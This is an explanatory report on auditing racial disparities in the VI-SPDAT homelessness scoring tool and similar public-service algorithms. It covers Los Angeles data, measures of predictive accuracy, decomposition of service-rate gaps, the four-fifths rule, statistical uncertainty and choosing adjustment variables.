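Whether people answer honestly matters even more. Suppose Ruth's true answers would give her an 8, the score an adult needs on the Los Angeles form to be referred for a supportive housing assessment. She drinks, but she is talking to a stranger in a busy office and fears that admitting it will count against her, so she denies it and scores 7. Case managers are told not to volunteer the score or explain how it works, so she may never learn that her lie made her seem less in need of a home.

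*L.A.'s Scoring System for Subsidized Housing Gives Black and Latino People*, from The Markup, describes Chantel Jones, a Black woman who scored too low for housing at her first interview. A couple of years later, she took the survey again with a case manager she trusted more, said more about her drinking and mental health, and scored higher. She moved into a studio apartment about a year after that.

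Interviewers can also push scores up. A worker who matches people to housing told The Markup that some case managers were notorious for giving everyone on their caseload a 17, because they knew high scores led to housing. Others had started their first social services job a week earlier and had no training.

CESTTRR surveyed 45 service providers in 2020. More than two-thirds called the sensitivity of the questions a serious challenge, 52% cited clients' trust and 38% language barriers. Only 13% thought the tool worked very well for White clients, and only 6% for Black clients. In later interviews, staff and clients said the assessment often took place at the first meeting, and one client had not realised it was an assessment.

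None of this establishes that one group hides more than another. An auditor who can link interviews to other records could test it by comparing disclosure rates:

disclosure rate = people who report an event and have a record of it ÷ everyone with a record of it

If 80% of White people with a recent hospital stay mention it and only 60% of Black people do, the tool will underrate the Black group even if both groups have had the same number of stays. The auditor should also compare scores by interviewer and setting, since one case manager who scores generously and has mostly White clients could create a gap even if no one withheld information.

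### How well the scores tracked harm

The strongest evidence on whether VI-SPDAT scores measure vulnerability comes from Los Angeles. CESTTRR linked 71,747 assessments of 54,543 adults, conducted from July 2015 to October 2018, with county records for the following two years. The researchers worked with an advisory board that included people who had been homeless to choose adverse events as measures of vulnerability: an emergency or inpatient visit to a county hospital, a mental health crisis, a jail booking or probation, a substance use diagnosis, or death.

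They measured accuracy with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who had an adverse event scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not. The VI-SPDAT's AUC was 0.54, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1.0 is perfect.

Earlier studies had suggested the same. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis in Allegheny County that found scores did not significantly predict whether people returned to homelessness services. The county later replaced the tool.

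A model using about 100 pieces of information, including earlier contacts with county agencies, reached 0.83, so the low figure does not mean that adverse events are unpredictable. Some of the improvement may be circular, though, because a person who habitually uses county hospitals will appear in the county's records both before and after the assessment.

For racial bias, CESTTRR looked at people who did have an adverse event and asked how far the tool had underrated their risk:

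generalised false negative rate = average of (1 − predicted risk) among people who had the event

Calibration compares outcomes among people with the same score, whereas this measure compares scores among people with the same outcome. The rate was 54% for White people, 5.9 percentage points higher for Black people and 3.2 points higher for Latino people. Among people who later came to harm, Black and Latino people had received lower scores than White people.

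That is better evidence of bias than a simple gap in scores, but it has the same problem as the proxy it relies on. Police may arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct. If so, a jail booking is weaker evidence of vulnerability for them, and part of the 5.9 points could reflect policing. But people who avoid hospitals out of distrust will have fewer recorded events than their health warrants, which would make the tool look fairer than it is. An auditor could repeat the calculation without the jail and probation records, then with deaths alone, and see whether the gap remains. There are too few deaths to settle much by themselves, but they depend far less on who seeks care or whom the police stop.

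### The gap in Los Angeles

The Markup used a public records request to obtain scores from the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority (LAHSA), a joint city and county agency. The file held 158,509 assessments from January 2016 to October 2022, with only the latest for each client. The reporters removed family assessments, which identified only the head of household, leaving 139,931. They recalculated every score from the answers and matched the official total in 98.9% of cases. They then compared the share of each group in the agency's highest priority band, which began at a score of 12 for adults.

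| Share in the highest band | White | Latino | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, 2016–2022 | 32% | 28% | 26% |
| Adults, 2021 | 39% | 35% | 33% |
| Young people's version, 2021 | 67% | 56% | 46% |

The gaps between White people and the other two groups were statistically significant, and they shrank only slightly when the reporters adjusted for year, sex, age band, veteran status and part of the county. Black adults earned a point less often than White adults on every component, so no single question was responsible. The widest gap was on substance use, where 24% of Black adults and 35% of White adults earned the point. Among young people, the widest gap was on mental health, where 30% of Black people and 45% of White people earned it.

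The gap in those two components could mean that Black people disclosed less. Dennis Culhane, a social policy professor whom The Markup interviewed, suggested that they may be more hesitant to describe their history with doctors or the police. But the gap could equally mean that fewer Black people in the system had drinking or drug problems, since high rents and discrimination can make people without those problems homeless. The Markup's data include no independent measure of need, so they show that scores differed but can't show that the difference was unfair. CESTTRR's comparison of people who later came to harm makes unfairness considerably more likely. The data also don't show who had taken the survey more than once. If White clients more often got a second interview with someone they trusted, as Jones did, that alone would raise their scores.

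The cutoff used in practice also differed from the band's starting score of 12. According to CESTTRR, more than 60% of those assessed met the older threshold of 8, while 8% received permanent supportive housing (a subsidised home with support services) within a year and 12% within two. One matcher told The Markup that she began with people who scored 17, 16 or 15. The disparity among those top scorers probably mattered most for who got a home. Anyone can calculate it, because The Markup published its code and a cleaned version of the data.

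LAHSA acknowledged "troubling racial disparities" in its assessment system and told The Markup that it had limited the use of the adult survey. It also said that the bias did not affect housing placements. CESTTRR's data offer some support for this, since 51% of the people who received permanent supportive housing from 2016 to 2018 were Black, a larger share than among those above any VI-SPDAT cutoff the researchers examined. Staff used more than the score, since 14% of people in that housing had no VI-SPDAT score. However, a group's share of the places is not its service rate, and neither measure accounts for how much help each group needed. The Markup could not check LAHSA's claim about placements because its file gave only each person's current status.

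### From ranking to threshold to a new tool

OrgCode announced in December 2020 that communities should phase out the VI-SPDAT. Los Angeles kept it but changed how it used the score. The Los Angeles Coordinated Entry System's *CES Permanent Supportive Housing Prioritization and Matching Guidance* (2023) required adults either to have a score of 8 or to be put forward by staff at a case conference. They also had to be enrolled in a participating programme and, in most cases, to have identity documents on file. Staff then ranked the qualifying adults, mainly by how long they had been homeless or enrolled.

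Before that change, matchers worked down from 17, so the disparity among top scorers mattered. Afterward, a 17 gave no advantage over an 8, so an auditor should examine the disparity at the cutoff of 8. Group differences in documents and recorded time homeless also became more important.

By April 2026 the county was training staff on a replacement for the VI-SPDAT for adults. LA County Homeless Services and Housing's *Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training* describes a 19-question survey that assesses vulnerability to adverse events. The survey has the same length and purpose as the tool CESTTRR designed, which raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.60 and cut the false-negative gaps to 0.7 points for Black people and 0.2 for Latino people. A version built for accuracy alone had reached 0.64, but the researchers gave up some of that accuracy to narrow the racial gaps.

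The CESTTRR builds the proxy into its points. Most answers earn one point, but detention for more than 24 hours in the past six months earns five, probably because jail bookings are among the events the tool predicts. If police detain one group more readily, its members will receive higher scores. A higher score here helps people get housing, so the bias would favour that group, but it would still move its members ahead of people whose troubles never involved the police.

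The gains in fairness also depend on the cutoff. CESTTRR recommended giving priority to people with 17 or more points, about 5% of those assessed in the past, and found that accuracy and fairness got steadily worse below that level. A county that lowered the cutoff to fill more housing could lose much of the improvement, even if it kept the same questions.

These figures all come from applying new weights to old VI-SPDAT answers. The researchers tried the reworded questions on 49 clients, mostly to learn whether people were comfortable with them, and did not keep the answers. If the new wording leads people to disclose more, as intended, scores will rise even for people whose circumstances are the same, and more than 5% will reach 17. So an auditor of the Los Angeles tool needs scores from real interviews that use the new questions, and then a year or two of outcomes to compare them with.

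## Measuring service rates and splitting the gap

Two groups can have identical scores and very different chances of getting the service. Suppose 80% of the people in need in group A are assessed, but only 60% of those in group B are. In both groups, 30% of the people assessed score high. Staff refer 60% of the high scorers, and no one else, to a provider. In group A, 75% of the people referred enrol, compared with 50% in group B.

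Among people assessed, the service rate is 0.30 × 0.60 × 0.75 = 13.5% for group A and 0.30 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 9% for group B. Among people in need, it is 0.80 × 13.5% = 10.8% for A and 0.60 × 9% = 5.4% for B, so a person in need in group A is twice as likely to get the service as one in group B. An auditor who started from the assessment file would put A's rate at only 1.5 times B's, and one who compared scores would find no disparity.

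### How much each step contributes

The ratio between the two overall rates is the product of the ratios at each step, here 1.33 × 1 × 1 × 1.5 = 2. It is hard to say what share of a product each step is responsible for, but logarithms turn products into sums, because ln(*x* × *y*) = ln *x* + ln *y*. So an auditor can calculate

step's share = ln(A's rate at the step ÷ B's rate at the step) ÷ ln(A's overall rate ÷ B's overall rate)

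| Step | Group A | Group B | Ratio | Logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In need who reach assessment | 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 0.288 | 42% |
| Assessed who score high | 30% | 30% | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |
| High scorers whom staff refer | 60% | 60% | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |
| Referred who enrol | 75% | 50% | 1.50 | 0.405 | 58% |
| In need who enrol | 10.8% | 5.4% | 2.00 | 0.693 | 100% |

The largest share of the gap arises after referral, so the auditor should first ask why half of B's referrals fail. Providers may be turning people away, or the homes offered may be too far from where B's members work.

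Shares become useless when steps have opposite effects on the gap. If A's rate is 1.5 times B's at one step and 0.7 times B's at another, the overall ratio is 1.05 and the shares are about 830% and −730%. In that case, it is better to report the ratio at each step. The method also fails if nobody in a group gets past a step, because zero has no logarithm.

Managers often want to know how many percentage points fixing each step would add, but the answer depends on which step is fixed first. Raising B's assessment rate to 80% would add 1.8 points to its service rate among people in need, and then raising its enrolment rate to 75% would add 3.6. In the reverse order, each change would add 2.7. Averaging over the two orders gives 2.25 points for assessment and 3.15 for enrolment. The Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates*, a manual for demographers, covers rates that, like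 this one, are the product of several factors. A recent study of cancer cases, *Bladder cancer in Africa, 2010–2023*, averaged over all six orders of its three factors.

### Kitagawa's two-part split

The chain of steps works neatly in the example because only high scorers can get the service. In many services, people at every score have some chance, so the auditor needs to know whether a gap arises because the groups' scores differ or because people with the same score receive the service at different rates depending on their group.

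Demographers have a similar problem with death rates. A town full of retired people has a high death rate even if it is a healthy place to live, so a fair comparison of two towns has to separate their residents' ages from the death rate at each age. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to do this in 1955. An audit can use the same method, with scores in place of ages and service rates in place of death rates.

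Let *p*(*s*) be the share of a group's assessed members who have score *s*, and *r*(*s*) the group's same-score service rate. In the form that Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, set out for yes-or-no outcomes,

A's service rate − B's service rate = Σ [*p*A(*s*) − *p*B(*s*)] × average *r*(*s*) + Σ [*r*A(*s*) − *r*B(*s*)] × average *p*(*s*)

where Σ means adding up over all scores and each average is the simple average of the two groups' figures. The sum that starts with the difference in *p* is the score part, the gap that goes with different scores. The sum that starts with the difference in *r* is the same-score part, the gap that goes with different treatment at equal scores.

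In this invented example, each group has 1,000 assessed people, and the last two columns are in percentage points.

| Score | Share of A | Share of B | A's service rate | B's service rate | Score part | Same-score part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | 50% | 5% | 5% | −0.5 | 0 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 20% | 25% | 0 | −1.5 |
| High | 30% | 20% | 50% | 40% | +4.5 | +2.5 |
| All | 100% | 100% | 23% | 18% | +4.0 | +1.0 |

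The share of members who score high is 10 percentage points larger in group A than in the other group, and the average service rate for high scorers is 45%, so high scorers add 4.5 points to the part of the gap associated with scores. A's high scorers also have a service rate 10 points higher, and on average 25% of a group scores high, so they add 2.5 points to the part associated with treatment at equal scores. Across all scores, the gap is 5 points, with 4 associated with scores and 1 with treatment at equal scores.

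That single point combines two larger differences that mostly cancel. A's high scorers do 10 points better than B's, while its middle scorers do 5 points worse. Kitagawa later warned that no summary figure can replace a detailed comparison of the specific rates, according to the history of these methods in *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2015). An auditor should print the whole table, not just the summary figure.

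Instead of averages, the auditor could use B's service rates alone to calculate the score part and B's shares alone to calculate the same-score part. The two parts would then be 3.5 and 0.5 points, leaving 1 point of the gap in neither. This leftover, called the interaction, arises because A has more people in the band where it also has the higher service rate. Kitagawa's two-part split adds half of it to each part. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), a study of job vacancies, keeps the interaction separate in its main results and then checks them against the two-part version, which is sensible if the interaction is large.

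Kitagawa also devised a version for ratios. In the table, A's service rate is 1.28 times B's. This ratio is the product of 1.22, from differences in scores, and 1.05, from differences in treatment at equal scores.

As Oaxaca and Sierminska point out, you can calculate the split from the rates and shares alone, so an agency that cannot release individual records for privacy reasons can still supply them. Anyone can also calculate it from published figures, such as those from Allegheny County.

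### Why neither part is a causal effect

The split is arithmetic, so it gives an answer for any two groups and any characteristic, even one that had no influence on anyone's treatment. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026) shows that the split follows from the same product rule as similar formulas in thermodynamics and the study of natural selection.

Giving both groups the same scores might not shrink the gap by the full score part, because the number of places is limited. If the agency changed the tool so that B had A's scores, and B's service rate at each score stayed the same, B's overall rate would rise from 18% to 21.5%, which is 35 more people served out of 1,000. But the agency had only 410 places for the two groups together, and changing the tool would not add homes. With more people scoring high, service rates at each score would have to fall.

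The same-score part is just as easy to misread. In a housing audit, B's high scorers might enrol less often because staff favour A, or because fewer of them are veterans or meet some other eligibility rule. When Ronald Oaxaca developed a closely related method for wages in 1973, he interpreted the corresponding part of the pay gap between men and women as discrimination. The bladder cancer study describes its rate component as mathematical rather than causal, and notes that changes in detection, registration or treatment could explain it.

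A small score part doesn't mean that scores are unimportant. The Census Bureau notes that race may help predict whether a person is poor, while a change in a country's racial make-up may explain little of the change in its poverty rate between two years. In this section's opening example, nobody gets the service without a high score, but the score part is zero because the groups' scores are the same. The whole 4.5-point gap among people assessed therefore falls in the same-score part. Neither part includes unequal access to assessment, because the calculation leaves out people without scores.

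### Percentage points or ratios

Suppose one programme serves 40% of group A and 30% of group B, and another serves 4% and 2%. The gap is 10 percentage points in the larger programme and 2 in the smaller one, but the ratio of group A's rate to group B's is 1.33 in the larger programme and 2 in the smaller one. Whether the smaller programme is fairer depends on which measure the auditor picks.

A gap in percentage points converts directly into a number of people. In the smaller programme, with 1,000 people in each group, B would need 20 more places to match A. The gap in points is also the same size whether the auditor counts people who were served or people who were not, whereas the ratio changes. A's members are twice as likely as B's to get a place in the smaller programme (4% against 2%), but B's are only 1.02 times as likely as A's to go without one (98% against 96%).

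Ratios show better than differences how the odds look to people competing for places, especially when few people get one. If one group's rate is 4% and another's is 2%, the gap is only 2 points, but people in the second group have half the chance of getting a place. An auditor should report both the ratio and the difference, along with the rates themselves and the number of people each rate is based on.

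### When places run out

Scarcity can make the two measures diverge within one programme. Suppose the agency now ranks the 2,000 people in the split example strictly by score band. It serves the high band first, then the middle band, then the low band, and chooses at random within a band when there aren't enough places for everyone in it.

| Places | A's service rate | B's service rate | Gap | Ratio |
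|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6% | 4% | 2 points | 1.50 |
| 500 | 30% | 20% | 10 points | 1.50 |
| 1,100 | 60% | 50% | 10 points | 1.20 |
| 2,000 | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 1.00 |

A manager who tracked only the gap in points would conclude that cutting the programme from 500 places to 100 had made it much fairer.

In *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, Moon and Guha (2026) compare strict ranking with weighted shares, where each category of people gets a fixed proportion of the places. They assume that everyone in a category has the same chance of getting a place, so the same-score part of Kitagawa's decomposition is zero and the whole disparity comes from differences in how groups are distributed across categories.

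Their example uses October 2024 shelter counts from a large North American city and assumes that families get housing priority over single adults. This benefits refugee claimants because a larger share of them are in families. With places for 5% of the shelter population, or 468 people, strict ranking serves 5.5% of refugee claimants and 4.4% of everyone else. Refugee claimants' chance of being served is 1.1 percentage points higher, or 26% higher in relative terms (calculated before rounding). Giving 70% of the places to families and 30% to single adults cuts the relative gap to 13%.

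Moon and Guha argue that policymakers may accept the arrangement because the gap in points looks small, while a person waiting for a home is more likely to notice the ratio. This is plausible, but they did not ask people in shelters how they saw the gap.

They also argue that under strict ranking the ratio can become arbitrarily large as resources run out. This is true only if one group is almost absent from the top category. In one of their examples, the service rates are 40% and 1%, a ratio of 40. Adding one point to each rate lowers the ratio to about 20 but leaves the gap at 39 points. In the shelter example, the ratio favors refugees by the same amount whether the city has 50 places or 468, as long as all the places go to families.

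Weighted shares reduce the disparity by giving places to people with lower priority. In the invented example, reserving 50% of 100 places for high scorers, 30% for the middle band and 20% for low scorers would lower the ratio from 1.50 to 1.17. But half the places would go to people who had not scored high, which is a serious drawback if the scores measure need well. Moon and Guha chose their 70–30 weights arbitrarily, so the 13% is only one of many possible results. Weights proportional to the size of each category would remove the disparity entirely, but they would also remove any priority for families.

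### The four-fifths benchmark

Auditors often want a threshold for an acceptable ratio, and the most common one comes from American employment law. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths (0.80) of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring procedure disadvantages a group. In the opening example, B's service rate is 0.67 of A's among people assessed and 0.50 of A's among people in need, so both ratios are below the threshold.

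The rule is part of guidelines on employee selection. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces anti-discrimination law at work, adopted them in August 1978, according to its *Questions & Answers*. The 0.8 threshold is not specific to housing or child protection, and it is an awkward boundary even in hiring. In the Barcelona audit, women's shortlisting ratios for mid-salary and better-paid jobs are fairly similar but fall on opposite sides of it.

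A service with many steps can also pass the test at each step but fail it overall. If B's rate is 0.9 times A's at each of five steps, B's overall rate is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, times A's.

The benchmark can be misleading when applied to investigations. Suppose a benefits agency investigates 2% of group A and 4% of group B, so it investigates B's members twice as often. If the auditor treats not being investigated as the favourable outcome, the rates are 98% and 96%, and their ratio of 0.98 passes comfortably.

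The ratio's most serious weakness is that it ignores the size of the groups. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule*, an early study, showed that the rule can lead to large errors, both finding a disparate impact where there is none and missing a real one. Suppose two groups of 20 people each have the same 20% chance of getting a service. By luck alone, one group's rate will be less than four-fifths of the other's about 71% of the time. Now suppose an agency serves 20% of one group and 17% of another, with 20,000 people in each. The ratio is 0.85, which passes the rule, although the second group gets 600 fewer places and the gap is far too large to put down to luck. Under the regulation, a gap that passes the rule can still count as disparate impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, but people who quote the rule often leave that out.

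The guidelines may soon be rescinded. The federal government's personnel office, OPM, has removed references to them from its hiring rules, citing a Justice Department opinion of 9 June 2026 that they are unlawful and unconstitutional because they encourage race-conscious decisions. The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, and that the change would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that disparate-impact law is one of the few existing ways to hold automated hiring systems to account. An auditor of a housing tool can still calculate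 the ratio if the guidelines are rescinded, but should present 0.8 as a convention borrowed from hiring.

### How much of a gap could be luck

The measured gap in service rates is uncertain even when an agency's records cover everyone it assessed, though agencies sometimes object that without a sample there is no sampling error. The auditor wants to know how the service generally treats the two groups, and in any one year a few enrolments depend on accidents such as which week an apartment came free.

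The standard-error formula for score disparities also works for service rates. If the 4.5-point gap in the opening example came from assessing 800 people in group A and 600 in group B, its standard error is 1.7 points. A 95% confidence interval, which extends about two standard errors on either side of the gap, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 points. With a tenth as many people and the same rates, it would run from −5.9 to 14.9 points.

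For a ratio, the auditor calculates the interval on the logarithm and converts it back:

standard error of ln(*r*A ÷ *r*B) = √[(1 − *r*A) ÷ *m*A + (1 − *r*B) ÷ *m*B]

where *r* is a group's service rate and *m* is the number of its members who got the service. With 108 people served in A and 54 in B, the interval around the ratio of 1.5 runs from 1.10 to 2.04. The formula depends mostly on the numbers served, not the numbers assessed, so a county with thousands of assessments and a dozen enrolments still knows very little about the ratio.

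The same-score part of Kitagawa's split has its own standard error. *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* traces a suitable formula to the statisticians Pearson and Tocher in 1915:

√{Σ *w*(*s*)² × *r*(*s*) × [1 − *r*(*s*)] × [1 ÷ *n*A(*s*) + 1 ÷ *n*B(*s*)]}

Here *w*(*s*) is the average share of people at score *s*, *r*(*s*) is the service rate for both groups combined at that score, and *n*(*s*) is the number of people in each group with that score. In the table above, this gives a standard error of 1.7 points, so a same-score part of 1 point could easily be due to chance. But the 10-point gap among high scorers is 2.2 times its standard error of 4.5 points, so it is harder to attribute to chance. Pearson and Tocher had already complained that standardised rates could miss differences in opposite directions.

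These problems are worse in small subgroups. If an auditor divides 2,000 people by five ethnic groups, two sexes and four age bands, the 40 subgroups have 50 people each on average, and some will have far fewer. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that fixed thresholds such as four-fifths raise false alarms in small groups and miss real disparities in large ones. Ferrara instead proposes conventional significance tests for large subgroups and Bayesian inference for small ones. Bayesian inference combines the data with a prior range of plausible rates. This avoids using the formulas above where they are least reliable, but when a subgroup has very few people, the result depends heavily on the prior range.

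Testing many subgroups also produces false alarms. Even if there were no real disparities, 20 independent tests at the usual 5% level would have a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" gap. The auditor should decide which comparisons matter before looking at the results, and treat any other gap as a lead to check against next year's data.

### When one person has several assessments

The formulas assume that each record is a different person. As with the Barcelona entries, repeated assessments of one person can distort a group's service rate and make an audit look more precise than it is.

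An auditor can estimate the loss of precision. When every person has *k* assessments, and the outcomes of one person's assessments have a correlation of *c*,

effective number of records = number of records ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1) × *c*]

If each person has four assessments and the correlation between them is 0.5, 1,000 records carry about as much information as 400 separate people would. The true standard error is then about 1.6 times what the ordinary formula gives.

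The simplest way to handle repeat assessments is to count each person once, using a rule chosen in advance, such as the first assessment in the period. The auditor should also allow everyone the same length of time to receive the service, say 12 months from that assessment. Otherwise, a group with many recent arrivals will appear to do badly. If the analysis needs every assessment, the auditor can estimate the standard error by repeatedly drawing people at random, with all their records, and recalculating the gap each time. Couples and families who are housed together raise the same problem, so the auditor should draw whole households in those cases.

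The choice of assessment also affects the two-part split. Suppose Ruth scores 7 in January and 8 in June, and enrols in housing in August. If high scores start at 8, she counts as a middle scorer by her first assessment and a high scorer by her second. When one group gets more second interviews, using first scores can move part of the gap from the score part to the same-score part, so it is worth calculating the split both ways.

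### "No significant gap"

If a gap is not statistically significant, luck could plausibly explain it, but there may still be a real difference between the groups. In the opening example, with 80 people from A and 60 from B, the gap among people assessed is not significant, even though A's service rate is one and a half times B's.

An audit's statistical power is the chance that its test will find a gap of a given size if the gap exists. A gap must be about 2.8 standard errors wide for a test at the 5% significance level to have an 80% chance of finding it. For two groups of equal size whose service rates average 10%, the smallest gaps an audit can detect with that power are roughly as follows.

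| People in each group | Smallest gap the audit can reliably detect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 points | 16% against 4% |
| 1,000 | 4 points | 12% against 8% |
| 10,000 | 1 point | 10.6% against 9.4% |

With 100 people in each group, an audit could easily miss one group being served three times as often as the other. Ferrara uses the term "no-power zone" for the range where there are too few data to reject the assumption of fairness. An agency with a small service will often be in this zone, and so will almost any agency when it looks at its smallest minorities. The auditor can combine several years of data, provided the rules and the tool stayed the same, or report that there are too few data to determine whether the service is fair.

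To show that a gap is small, the auditor has to decide beforehand what size of gap would matter and then check whether the confidence interval rules out a gap that large. If the agency regards 3 points as important, an interval from −1 to 1 point is good evidence that there is no important gap. An interval from −5.9 to 14.9 points is compatible both with no gap and with one almost five times the 3-point threshold, so it would be wrong to report it as evidence that there is no important gap.

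## Deciding which differences between people to adjust for

When an audit shows that two groups have different service rates, the agency will usually reply that the groups differ. One may include more veterans, or more people who have been homeless for years, and staff must give those people priority under the rules. An auditor can test this reply by adjustment, which means comparing the groups while holding some other characteristic equal. The arithmetic is simple, but adjusting for the wrong characteristic can make a gap disappear even when the service is unfair.

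### A gap that disappears

Suppose a county assesses 1,000 people in each of two groups, A and B, that have equal need. In group A, 40% of people have a certificate stating that they are chronically homeless, compared with 25% in group B. In both groups, the county houses 50% of the people with a certificate and 10% of those without one.

A's service rate = 0.40 × 50% + 0.60 × 10% = 26%

B's service rate = 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%

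The raw gap is 6 percentage points. The adjusted gap is zero, because A and B have the same service rate among people with certificates and the same rate among people without them. The raw gap measures how much less often the county houses B's members than A's, while the adjusted gap shows only whether the county treats members of the two groups differently when they have the same certificate status.

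Whether the certificates explain the gap or conceal unfairness depends on how people get them. Suppose an applicant must have been homeless for a year and have a disability, and must prove both with shelter records and a doctor's letter. Suppose also that 400 people in each group meet that definition. All 400 in A have the papers, but 150 in B don't, perhaps because they slept where no outreach worker went. In that case, the county houses 50% of the people in A who meet the definition and only 35% in B.

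But if only 250 of B's members actually met the definition, the certificates would track need, and the groups' needs would differ. The county's file would be the same in both cases.

| What the auditor holds equal | Gap if 400 people in each group meet the definition | Gap if 400 in A and 250 in B meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 points | 6 points |
| Having a certificate | 0 points | 0 points |
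| Meeting the definition | 6 points | 0 points |

An auditor should report both the raw and the adjusted gap. The auditor can't answer the agency's reply with the raw gap alone, and reporting only the adjusted gap would leave the paperwork unexamined. Only the last row distinguishes the two cases, and it requires evidence from outside the file. The auditor could ask a sample of people without certificates how long they have been homeless.

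### What each variable measures

*The Target Study* (Jackson, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) calls a characteristic "allowable" if there are moral reasons for letting it determine who gets a good such as healthcare. No statistical test can identify these characteristics, and *Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research* (2019) describes choosing them as a value judgement about equity. An auditor can at least make that judgement openly by asking what each variable measures.

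| What the variable measures | What to do | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Need for the service | Adjust for it | Whether the records capture both groups' need equally well |
| A legal requirement | Report the gap with and without it | Who wrote the rule, and who can prove they meet it |
| A preference | Adjust only if people had a real choice | Whether both groups got the same offers and information |
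| An earlier decision by the same system | Leave it out of the main comparison | Whether it also contains information about need |

Jackson and colleagues measure allowable characteristics no later than when people enter the study. Anything that happens to people afterwards, such as a failed phone call while they are on the waiting list, is part of what the audit examines.

Veteran status matters mainly as a legal requirement, because Congress funds some homes only for veterans. Suppose 15% of homeless men and 2% of homeless women in a county are veterans, and the county houses 60% of veterans and 15% of everyone else. Men's service rate is then about 22% and women's about 16%, and the gap disappears when the auditor compares men and women with the same veteran status. The auditor learns more by treating the reserved homes as a separate service and comparing men's and women's service rates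 for the rest. The adjusted comparison is also sensitive to a few cases, because 1,000 homeless women would include only about 20 veterans.

Disability can be both a reason someone needs housing and a legal requirement for getting it. A serious illness makes sleeping outside more dangerous, which is a reason to house someone sooner. A signed form proves the illness, but a person needs a doctor to get one. The auditor should therefore use health records or interview answers to identify people who are equally ill, then compare the share in each group who have the form.

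Data quality depends on which clinics and shelters kept records and shared them, so it is neither a need nor a preference. Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova (2024) studied records that leave out more about some groups than others, with no sign that anything is missing. They found that such gaps typically make disparities worse and standard methods for missing data typically fail to correct them. In Allegheny County, people with thin records get the fallback assessment, so an audit that compared only people with equally full records would leave out one of the ways the system might disadvantage a group.

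Prior service use is harder to classify because it covers very different events. A stay in intensive care is fairly good evidence of illness, although the health-cost algorithm showed that people's use of care also depends on their access to it. A night in a shelter depends on whether the shelter let the person in. If shelters turned away group B's families five years ago, an auditor who holds shelter nights equal treats those refusals as a lack of need.

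Neighbourhood rarely measures need, and in a segregated city, adjusting for it is close to adjusting for race. But adjusting for neighbourhood can still help show where a gap arises. *Propensity score analysis for health care disparities* (Choi, 2024) cites a study of emergency surgery in which the gap between Black and white patients shrank substantially after researchers adjusted for the hospital. The researchers concluded that differences between hospitals were an important source of the disparity, but did not treat them as an excuse for it. If a housing gap disappears when people are compared within the same neighbourhood, the auditor should look at what the offices in B's neighbourhoods lack.

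### Two opposite errors

Statisticians have long warned that leaving out a relevant difference can distort a comparison, a problem they call omitted-variable bias. It can make equal treatment look unequal, or hide unequal treatment. Suppose 30% of group A and 50% of group B are in serious need. The agency serves half of A's members in serious need but only 34% of B's, and 10% of everyone else in both groups. Both groups then have a service rate of 22%, so an auditor who ignores need will find no gap.

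*Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) describes the opposite error, included-variable bias, which comes from adjusting for things that don't justify the decision. One of its examples is *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 case in which the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high school diploma for jobs that could be done well without one. Black applicants were less likely to have diplomas. If an auditor had compared only applicants with the same education, the requirement would have seemed harmless.

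Jung and colleagues' main evidence is 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York from 2008 to 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people, so the odds of a frisk were about 1.7 times as high for the two minority groups. After they adjusted for everything recorded about a stop before the frisk, the ratio fell to about 1.2. But a frisk is meant to find weapons, and they estimate that 2.7% of the white people stopped were carrying one, compared with 1.5% of the Black people. A difference in risk therefore can't explain why officers frisked Black people more often.

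To find out which figure to believe, they simulated stops in which the chance of a frisk depended on the recorded circumstances but never directly on race. Among simulated people who were equally likely to have a weapon, the odds of a frisk were 1.6 times as high for Black people as for white people, and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic people. This could happen if officers frisked more readily in places where more Black and Hispanic people live, even though weapons were no more common there. The gap nearly disappeared when they adjusted for all the recorded circumstances.

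That result correctly shows that the simulated officers did not engage in what American lawyers call disparate treatment, meaning treating people differently because of race. But it does not detect disparate impact, which occurs when a practice that doesn't mention race still burdens one group without good reason. An auditor who adjusts for everything in the file should therefore state that the audit mainly tests for disparate treatment.

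Jung and colleagues propose a method in three steps, which they call risk-adjusted regression. The first step uses every recorded variable to estimate how likely a frisk is to find a weapon. The second compares decisions about people with the same estimated risk:

log-odds of a frisk = a term for the person's group + a function of estimated risk

The difference between two groups' terms is the disparity that risk does not account for. In a housing audit, the auditor could use neighbourhood to help estimate each person's need, but would then compare people with equal need, wherever they live. *A Calibrated Sensitivity Analysis for Weighted Causal Decompositions* (2024) makes a similar distinction in a health study. It treats only age and sex as allowable but uses the other variables in its calculations.

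The third step deals with what the records leave out. An officer may frisk someone because of an evasive answer, just as a caseworker may notice an infected wound. Jung and colleagues suppose there is a hidden yes-or-no factor of this kind and make assumptions about how common it is, how much it affects the decision and how much it affects the outcome. They then recalculate the disparity over a plausible range for each. The data can't supply these numbers, but the recalculation shows whether a modest hidden factor could account for the result.

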